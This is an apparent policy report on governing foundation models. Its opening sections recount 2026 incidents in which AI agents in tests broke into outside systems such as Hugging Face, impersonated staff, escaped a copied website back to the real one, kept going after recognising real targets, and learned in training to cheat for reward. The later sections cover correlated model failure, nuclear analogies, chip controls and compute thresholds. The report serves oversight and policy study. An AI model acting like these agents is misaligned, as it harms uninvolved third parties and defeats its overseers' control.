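These agents were clearly capable of harm. Those that attacked Hugging Face found unknown flaws in software and combined them with stolen credentials. They also achieved more together than they could have alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. But the damage was limited, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from its own incident. The premise therefore holds for costly break-ins, but extending it to catastrophes is still a forecast.

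OpenAI's case provides the strongest evidence on disposition, because the agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI also found a likely cause. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that both cheating and unauthorised probing of its systems had increased as training went on.

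Anthropic's three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and continued each time. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. The unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but admits that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

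How often agents exceed their limits depends heavily on the circumstances. AISI's agents did so in 8% of runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs. The gap probably reflects the tests more than the models, since AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet and given them a very hard task. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce attempts to compromise its systems more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for any single task, but incidents can still add up over many tasks. As a hypothetical example, if agents misbehaved in 5% of long and difficult tasks and better instructions cut this to 0.05%, a million such tasks would still produce 500 incidents.

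The opportunity arose in a different way each time. OpenAI's agents created it by exploiting a flaw, Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open by mistake, and AISI provided one on purpose. In each case, the operators had also switched off the filters that the released products use to block hacking. Operators can remove the opportunity more easily than they can change a model's disposition, but a test without internet access is less realistic, and customers buy agents largely because they can connect to email, code and financial systems.

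Oversight failed in each case, though not equally badly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Anthropic did not discover its earliest incident, from April, until it went looking in July. Neither of the two victims it had reached by the time of its report had noticed anything. AISI did better, although it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its agents began exceeding their limits on 25 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it stopped every run within about an hour. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* finds monitoring and controls lacking in all the documented cases. This is partly a selection effect, because a run that somebody stops at once never becomes a documented case.

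### Bad tests or bad behaviour

Many people interpret these events as badly run tests. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developer intends. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and weak governance. The legal news service Out-Law notes that AISI had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet, and that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI calls the July attack an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages between agents. On this view, the remedy is better security around tests, and the incidents reveal little about the products people use.

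The suspicion of a stunt is hard to sustain, because Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently, AISI was reporting its own lapse, and OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. The rest of the case is stronger and largely convincing for Anthropic, whose models had false information about where they were. However, Opus 4.7 continued even after it had recognised where it really was.

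The explanation works less well for OpenAI. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. The behaviour had begun two months earlier in ordinary training, so the hacking test cannot have been its only cause. AISI likewise found that some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve their task properly, although faulty instructions had made the task appear impossible to others unless they exceeded its scope.

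Later events also count against treating July as an isolated accident. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research organisation's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. A testing company, Trajectory Labs, had deliberately given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI has not verified. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an Italian report, adds that the model's built-in protections were switched on. After the first event the testers moved the agents to a copy of the website, but some of them recognised the copy and got back to the real one. Because the agents were told never to give up, these events are weak evidence about normal use, but they are better evidence that containment can fail even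 when testers expect trouble. ITPro also reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. If the account is accurate, the problem extends beyond hacking tests.

The two interpretations call for different rules. If poor security was the whole cause, a standard for test environments would be enough. But if training also produces agents that break rules when a task is hard, every company that gives them difficult work and broad access will face the same risk. The evidence suggests that both causes contributed, with training playing a larger part at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

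### Correlated failure

A foundation model can also cause widespread harm while staying within its limits, through correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they depend on the same model or provider.

Imagine ten banks, each with a tool that checks payments for fraud and fails on 1% of days. If the tools are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same day is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

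which for practical purposes is never. If all ten banks use one model, and it fails for all of them or for none, the probability is 1%, or three or four days a year. The average is the same in both cases, at 0.1 failed banks a day, so average losses are also the same if each failure costs a fixed amount. With independent tools, at least one bank has a bad day about 9.6% of the time, but the other banks can usually take over its payments. With a shared model bad days are rarer, and nobody is left to take over.

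Real systems fall somewhere in between. Suppose each tool still fails on about 1% of days, but a tenth of those failures come from a cause common to all the banks. The probability that all the tools fail on the same day is then about 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times the figure for independent tools. Even a small proportion of failures with a common cause therefore accounts for nearly all the risk of a general failure.

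Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) began the formal study of this problem in algorithms with *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, which models two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate, human evaluators. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the same list, with the same errors in it. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm assesses the remaining applicants independently. The paper proves that in some cases each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two together hire worse people than if both had used human evaluators. The result doesn't depend on any sudden breakdown. Bommasani and colleagues' worry about homogenization is a broader version of this concern, applied to products built on a few foundation models.

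Banks could respond by buying from different developers. This helps if one provider has an outage or withdraws its model, but it helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

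*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that a model grading other models' answers tends to favour models that resemble it. Both studies tested models that developers have since replaced, and both relied heavily on test questions, some of which may offer wrong answers that would tempt anyone. Human experts who learned from the same textbooks share errors too. The results therefore don't show how often ten banks' tools would fail together, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that the tools would fail independently.

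Similarity between models also weakens oversight. In an organisation of 700 people, if each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a crime, the probability that everyone would keep quiet would be below 0.1%. Seven hundred agents that are nearly all copies of one model provide much less protection, because whatever leads one copy to join an attack is likely to affect the others. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident had a related weakness. The three investigators had too much material to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

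### Why the market does not price these harms

Prices reflect only the costs that buyers and sellers bear. Hugging Face's losses came from a test it had not agreed to, and the companies that Claude broke into had no part in Anthropic's tests. Unless the law makes developers compensate such victims, developers benefit from quick testing and early release while others bear part of the risk. Developers' concern for their reputations partly corrects this, but only for harms that become known, and two of Anthropic's three victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic.

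The price doesn't reflect the risk of correlated failure either, but for a different reason. A bank that compares two fraud tools looks at how often each one fails, which in the example is 1% of the time whether or not its competitors use the same model. If the bank chooses the popular one, it becomes more likely that many banks' tools will fail at once, and most of the cost of that falls on other banks, their customers and perhaps the taxpayer. The bank may not know which model its competitors use.

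Banks do have some reason to choose different models, since a bank that keeps working while the others are down can win their customers. But the popular model may be popular because it fails less. If it failed on 0.1% of days instead of 1%, average losses would fall by 90%, and a regulator who insisted on variety would give up that reduction to avoid a rare day when all the banks fail at once. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for ten banks to fail together than one at a time. No single bank has much reason to work this out, because it would bear the full cost of choosing a less reliable model and receive only a small part of the benefit.

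## When a comparison with an earlier technology holds

Most proposals for correcting these market failures come with a precedent. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating technology, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. Arguments of this kind have a common form:

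- An instrument worked for an earlier technology because that technology had certain features.
- Foundation models have the same features.
- So the instrument should work for foundation models.

An official who is 70% sure of each premise, and treats the two as independent, should be 49% sure that both are true. If either is false, the instrument might still work, but the precedent is no longer a reason to expect that it will.

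The causal claim is usually harder to check. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), cites President Kennedy's prediction that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them. Inspections and treaties may explain this, but so may the superpowers' shared interest in stopping other countries from getting the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that scholars who use the comparison admit this difficulty, because there has been only one nuclear age to study and no one can observe what would have happened under other conditions.

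A policy instrument that worked for an earlier technology will carry over to foundation models only if they share the feature that made it work. Nuclear technology and foundation models both frighten people and attract great powers, but neither similarity matters if nuclear inspections worked because inspectors could weigh uranium. An advocate of AI inspections therefore has to say what inspectors would measure instead.

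### RAND's four cases

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these partly because influential people already cite them as models and partly because they differ widely from one another. He asks what resources a newcomer needs, whether the main uses are public or private, how serious the security risks are and whether people agree about them. He also asks whether governments can control any physical assets and whether the people involved share enough interests to develop common rules.

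The first four rows below give his scores for the earlier technologies, and the other three rows summarize his discussion. The entries for foundation models are based on the evidence available in 2026.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Foundation models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes for cyberattacks, uncertain for biology |
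| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No | High for building a leading model, low for altering an open-weight one |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not weights |
| Main uses | Public | Private | Public, later also private | Private | Mostly private |
| Agreement on the risk | Strong | Few risks foreseen | Present, then lost | Strong at first, later weaker | Weak |
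| Shared interests | Yes, in avoiding nuclear war | Yes, among engineers | Present, then lost | Yes, among a small group of researchers | Partial, among competing firms |

The score for cyberattacks reflects GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating and the break-in at Hugging Face. Leading models are hard to build, but that gives limited protection because open-weight models follow them closely in AISI's cyber tests.

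Some of the historical scores depend heavily on the date. Vermeer's "no" for the internet's security risks describes its early years, before anyone had connected it to power grids. His "no" for military uses of genetic engineering describes the mid-1970s, and he treats biological weapons as a separate subject. Both answers would probably change if he scored the technologies today. Anyone who wants to govern AI like the internet should therefore specify which period of the internet they mean, such as 1985 or 2026.

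Vermeer does not pick a winner. His conclusions are conditional:

- If AI poses serious and broad risks, takes substantial resources to build and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may be useful, including something like an IAEA.
- If AI poses minimal risks, governments could follow the example of the internet by funding research and leaving most standards to private bodies that work by consensus.
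- If AI poses substantial risks but almost anyone can build it, genetic engineering is the better model. Trusted scientific bodies would help researchers to agree on guidelines.

He includes encryption mainly as a warning. The US government tried to restrict the export of software and knowledge. This set national security against the interests of American firms, and people determined to get strong encryption got it anyway.

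This scheme is hard to apply in 2026 because foundation models meet all three conditions at once. An algebra tutor poses minimal risk. A new leading model with strong hacking abilities fits the nuclear case fairly well while its developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Once an open-weight model has similar abilities, the barriers fall and the genetic engineering case fits better. The same ability can therefore need one kind of governance this year and another the next, which was far less true of uranium enrichment.

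### Are advanced chips the uranium of AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments control advanced AI chips the way they control enriched uranium, by licensing sales, tracking each chip's location and carrying out inspections. The proposal is a good test of the method because its premises are unusually specific.

Control of nuclear material probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But according to Vermeer, dozens of countries have been able to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and most have not done so. A shortage of material can't explain the restraint of a country that could have obtained it. Controls on chips might therefore achieve less than the nuclear record suggests if the countries concerned don't also want to hold back.

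Advanced chips are scarce in the sense that matters for the comparison, because very few firms can make them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need. The paper also describes an emerging supply chain in China. The scarcity could end within years if China's industry catches up.

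Large collections of chips are also detectable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of Amazon's 960-megawatt data centre campus and the nuclear plant that powers it, and says both can be detected and monitored. Single chips are harder to find. According to Hatz, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concedes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. But designers can give chips features that no metal has. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests chips that estimate their location from signal delays and switch themselves off in a country where they are not allowed.

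Training a leading model requires chips, as building a bomb requires uranium or plutonium. *Superintelligence Strategy* supports this with a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used in training and performance on standard benchmarks. The most serious weakness in the comparison is that a model needs to be trained only once, whereas every bomb needs its own supply of nuclear material. Anyone who obtains the trained model's weights can copy them for almost nothing and run them on far fewer chips than training required.

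Chips also have many more uses than enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so an inspector who finds bomb-grade material has reason to suspect a weapons programme. Finding 10,000 advanced chips would reveal very little, because the same chips can run a tutor, a search for new drugs or a hacking tool. The inspector would have to find out how the chips were being used, and strict limits on them would burden many harmless users.

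Finally, physics sets a minimum for the uranium in a bomb, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes N chips to train today, that inspectors can reliably find any group of more than L chips, and that the number needed halves every d years. The time until somebody could train the model unnoticed is then

t = d × log₂(N / L)

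In an invented example, if 10,000 chips were needed, inspections could detect as few as 1,000, and the number needed halved every year, the controls would last about 3.3 years. If the number halved every six months, they would last about 1.7 years. Making inspections ten times more sensitive would add another 3.3 years in the first case. Faster chips would shorten all these periods.

The cost of the most capable models, by contrast, has risen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calculated in 2024 that, if past trends continued, training a leading system would cost about 2.2% of US GDP in 2032, roughly the yearly cost of the Apollo programme. This was an extrapolation, and the paper considered such spending unlikely without immense returns. The rising cost nevertheless explains why chip controls may work much better against somebody trying to build the next leading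 model than against somebody trying to reproduce an old one. The comparison with uranium is quite good when the aim is to stop someone building the next leading model. Controls meant to prevent the reproduction of older models can only delay the spread of an ability, and governments would need to use that time to prepare.

### What an imperfect analogy is good for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that writers often use the comparison in ways that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike, so she would not regard the mixed result above as a failure.

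One use of the nuclear comparison is to borrow concepts. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. *Superintelligence Strategy* adapts this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from seeking dominance through AI because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. Another use is to learn what to avoid, for example by studying why the United States failed to keep its wartime bomb project secret from Soviet spies. The comparison can also make ambitious proposals harder to dismiss as absurd, since serious people considered international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and a similar idea could be discussed for AI.

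Hatz is right about borrowed concepts and ambitious ideas, since a poor analogy can still suggest a good idea that people then judge on its merits. A warning depends more on the analogy being sound. Someone who argues that secrecy will fail for AI because it failed for the atomic bomb needs to know why it failed and whether AI companies have the same weakness. Hatz's method also somewhat favours the comparison, because she included only works that engaged with nuclear history in enough depth and made recommendations for AI. She acknowledges strong criticism of the comparison in newspapers and magazines, but most of it falls outside her sample.

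Her review gives little support to copying institutions directly. Most studies that consider an IAEA for AI also stress its limitations, such as the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. The works on domestic safety rules are more optimistic. This makes sense, because they draw on aviation and medicines as well as nuclear power, and a national regulator does not need the consent of rival states.

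### Objections and convenient precedents

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. AI is general-purpose, so no clear line separates its peaceful uses from its harmful ones. It is digital, so nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. Private companies also develop most of it, building 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

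The objection about digital copies is the strongest because no law or treaty can change the fact it rests on. The objection about peaceful uses is weaker than it looks. Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies that most crises over nuclear proliferation were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. States drew that line through long negotiations, so AI may lack one in 2026 partly because states have negotiated so little about it. But nuclear negotiators had a measurable property to negotiate about, the degree of enrichment. Private ownership seems the least serious problem, at least within one country, since governments already regulate private airlines and drug companies. It matters more for a treaty, because a government can't promise restraint on behalf of firms it doesn't control.

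More generally, people may choose the precedent that suits them. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, reaches different conclusions depending on the precedent. Comparing AI with nuclear technology leads him to safety controls, the Industrial Revolution leads him to training and infrastructure, and earlier waves of computing lead him to expect a few dominant producers and very wide use.

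In 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China to supplying North Korea with nuclear weapons, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, replied that a chip is not enriched uranium and that China will eventually make its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* reports that he considers export controls a failure that has backfired. Nvidia would like to sell more chips, and Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer, but these interests don't make either man wrong. Huang's point about Chinese production is a real objection to the premise that chips are scarce, and one can check it without trusting him. Amodei's comparison is harder to defend as stated, because a chip is at most an ingredient, while North Korea would be receiving a finished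 weapon.

Looking at several precedents together makes it harder to pick a convenient one. Aidinoff and Kaiser recommend this in *We've Been Here Before*, and criticize policymakers for relying too often on a single famous episode. They examine nuclear secrecy, genetic engineering in the 1970s and forensic technologies such as the polygraph, and conclude that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to sustain innovation that deserves public trust. The shorter version of their essay, *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been sufficient.

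"Never" is a strong conclusion to draw from three main cases, which are not equally good evidence. The polygraph's inventor wanted to spread his machine, so its history is weak evidence about experts who sincerely try to restrain themselves. It is better evidence that control in one setting doesn't carry over to another. American judges largely kept the polygraph out of court, but by 1983 employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. The narrower claim that experts' own rules do not suffice once a technology has left the laboratory has better support and is more relevant to models already used in schools and hospitals.

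Vermeer and the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser disagree about why genetic engineering went well. Vermeer gives most of the credit to the scientists who paused their experiments and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions. Aidinoff and Kaiser consider the meeting a small part of a longer process, in which residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other cities negotiated local rules. A government that wants to repeat the success should bring developers together and help them to agree if Vermeer is right, but should also give people outside the industry the power to refuse if Aidinoff and Kaiser are right.

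## What the rules attach to: the use, the model, the developer or the computing power

The Asilomar precautions and the local rules in Cambridge dealt mainly with experiments. Once companies wanted to sell engineered organisms and plant them in fields, governments had to decide whether to regulate them based on the product and its use or on the technique used to make it. The United States and Europe chose differently, and the results are relevant to a similar choice about foundation models.

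### Engineered organisms in America and Europe

In 1986 the US government published its Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws. Agencies kept their own fields, applying food law to engineered food and pesticide law to engineered pesticides. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products* traces the policy to an assumption that the process of biotechnology posed no special risks. David Kingsbury, who headed the White House group behind the guidelines, said that "a given product is regulated as a product, not by the technique", according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Separate Agencies Remain but Review Period Speeded Up*. Agencies still gave technique some weight, since they singled out organisms that combined genes from different genera. Industry praised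 the framework, while critics in Congress and environmental groups called it both too cumbersome and too lenient.

The European Community's 1990 directive covered organisms because genetic engineering had altered them, whatever their intended use. Anyone who wanted to release or sell one needed authorisation. A 2001 directive replaced the 1990 one and kept the same criterion.

American farmers adopted engineered soybeans and maize within a few years of their launch in the mid-1990s, while European farmers have grown almost no engineered crops except one insect-resistant maize. The EU stopped approving new ones for several years around 2000. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals. The choice of trigger can't explain all of this, because national governments also had a say in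 each approval and mad cow disease had recently damaged Europeans' confidence in food regulators.

The effect of either approach on public trust is harder to judge. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory System for Biotechnology Products* (January 2017) acknowledged that the American system was so complex that the public could struggle to understand how agencies judged safety, and that smaller firms had trouble with it too. The American approach also depends on every new product fitting an old statute. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) examined whether the products expected over the next decade would all fit, and which agency, if any, would regulate the rest.

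Europe's trigger became outdated for a different reason. Gene editing can make small changes that could also occur in nature, but in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the 2001 directive covered organisms made this way. Inspectors then had to distinguish edited plants from conventionally bred ones, which was not always possible because the two can have identical DNA.

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) now treats an edited plant like a conventional one if the changes are small enough. Each edit may insert or replace up to 20 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) or delete any number of them. The limit is three edits in each protein-coding sequence and 20 in each copy of the genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, could have up to 120. Breeders may also insert longer stretches of DNA that conventional breeding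 could have introduced. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide don't qualify, however small the edit.

The regulation applies from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes it as a change from regulating the process to regulating the final plant. However, organic farmers still may not use edited plants, and seed bags must carry a label. Legislators evidently thought many buyers still cared about the process. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) adds that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no comparable route to market.

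A threshold based on training compute is also a rule about process, because it depends on how much computation was used to train a model rather than on what the model can do. It is open to both European problems, because techniques change and officials can't always verify the process from the finished product. Anyone can count the weights of an open-weight model, but they would need the developer's records to learn how much text it was trained on. The EU could switch to measuring the plant because laboratories can read its DNA. But nobody can tell how good a model is at hacking by reading its weights, so legislators can't simply copy the reform.

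### Four possible targets

A rule on use covers an activity, such as lending or diagnosis, regardless of the model. A rule on the model applies to any model with certain abilities or other properties. A rule on the developer covers a company's overall conduct once the company is large enough or spends enough on AI. A rule on computing power applies to anyone who uses or supplies more than a set amount.

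The best argument for regulating how models are used is that the harm depends on the use. A model that writes children's stories may produce unsuitable material, one that drafts legal documents may invent facts or expose a client's secrets, and one that writes code may introduce security flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule covering all these applications has to leave out the details that make each of them risky.

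Rules on use also burden many more people. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticises a Texas bill, HB 1709, on these grounds. The bill would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users (other than small businesses) of AI that made decisions affecting people's access to jobs or services. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have had to assess a social network before advertising a job there, because the network's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This objection is partly about drafting, since a narrower bill could have covered only the hiring decision. It is harder to answer the paper's other objection, that a hospital using a model is unlikely to detect that training has made it deceptive. The attack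 on Hugging Face, moreover, happened without any customer.

Rules on the model place the duty on the firm that can find a fault in the model before thousands of others build on it. Deciding which models to cover is difficult. Testing for dangerous abilities seems the most direct method, but if a positive result brings developers under the law, they have a reason not to test. Abilities are also hardest to establish during training, when some of the danger may arise.

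The model is also only part of the product. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The Hugging Face attack supports their general point but not the one about size, because its roughly 700 agents were mostly copies of one advanced model. Developers constantly change their models, so if each "new" model triggers a duty, the law needs a definition of "new" that excludes minor changes but not important ones.

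### How compute thresholds work

The attraction of computing power is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It can be a target in its own right. President Biden's 2023 order, for instance, required companies to report very large computing clusters as well as very large training runs. More often, legislators use training compute as a stand-in for a model's abilities. The usual estimate is

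training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

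The EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most American laws and proposals set their threshold at 10²⁶. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text would need about 111 billion weights to reach the European threshold and 1.1 trillion to reach the American one. With 400 billion weights, its training would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the two.

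The EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses such a risk. A developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts this with American bills, which tend to combine a higher threshold with a test of cost or revenue.

### What the estimate leaves out

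The formula covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or solved problems. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the standard view when compute thresholds first appeared was that about 1% of the training computation came after the first stage, but by mid-2025 observers put the share at 10% to 20%. If it were 20% for the smaller model above, the total would rise to 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model would cross the EU's threshold only if the share were 37%. Some of the most useful reinforcement learning may need relatively little computation, so a model's abilities could improve greatly with little change in the count.

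Regulators must also decide which computation counts toward the threshold. One question is whether to include computation repeated after a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, or used to try a technique that achieves nothing. Two American states could decide differently, so the same model could be above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

Training compute does not include the computation a model performs when it is used. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, worked through a problem at length before answering and did better on many tasks when it had more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a 70-billion-weight model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce 1,000 tokens and a thousand times as many to produce a million. The model may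 solve a problem on the longer attempt that it would fail on the shorter one, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates an even bigger gap. Training a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens generated by the 400-billion-weight model takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts computation used to generate training data, which adds about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, although the small model may have acquired a good part of the abilities that took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to create in the larger one.

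Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold just as they weaken controls on chips. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029. Cheaper chips will also bring more ordinary models above the threshold. It can therefore miss a dangerous small model while covering a harmless large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that officials with little technical expertise would then spread their attention over too many firms. Legislators can plan for revision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft of June 2026 would require yearly recommendations on its key definitions from 2028, and California's law has a similar provision.

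Supporters of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, defended its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a rough proxy. That defence is reasonable if the threshold only selects models for closer examination, because officials can then dismiss the harmless ones. It fails if the threshold alone determines which models the rules cover, because then nobody has a duty to examine a model below it.

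A threshold for new models also does not settle how to treat firms that alter existing ones. The EU treats such a firm as the provider of a model only if the alteration uses more than a third of the original's training compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 400-billion-weight model. Fine-tuning that model on 10 million tokens, which might be enough to remove its refusals, would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of the threshold. Ball's draft statute instead defines anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. This definition needs an additional test of size or danger, because it covers a firm that makes a model better at teaching algebra as well as one that removes safeguards.

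### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by applying the law to large developers. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, and lawmakers without a technical background can understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods. The law could then cover risks that don't come from a particular model, such as the theft of an algorithm or an employee sabotaging security systems. Developers could report regularly on what they had discovered in any of their models, so nobody would have to decide which models were new.

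Supporters of regulating the developer cite finance as a precedent. American law regulates drugs mainly one product at a time, but it regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks works well for a hosted model, whose safety depends on daily monitoring and security, but less well for an open-weight model, which, like the pill, the company no longer controls after release.

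A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that so few firms are near the frontier that the split would be obvious. They admit that rules for the largest developers won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, including to small firms, and they have no very good answer beyond strengthening society's defences.

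Most of the recent laws and proposals combine a test of the model with a test of the developer. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, as eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, uses the EU's lower compute threshold but also requires the developer to meet one of two financial tests. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, measures training by its cost in dollars, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework has no model test and would require every AI company to obtain a charter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style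 Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), though it doesn't define an AI company.

| Law or proposal | Test of the model | Test of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California and New York laws | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Main duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue, with more duties above $500 million |
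| Anthropic's framework | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million in computing costs | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Jayapal's framework | None | Any AI company, with approval by Congress at a value of $1 billion or more |

By late November 2026, Congress had passed none of the federal proposals in the table.

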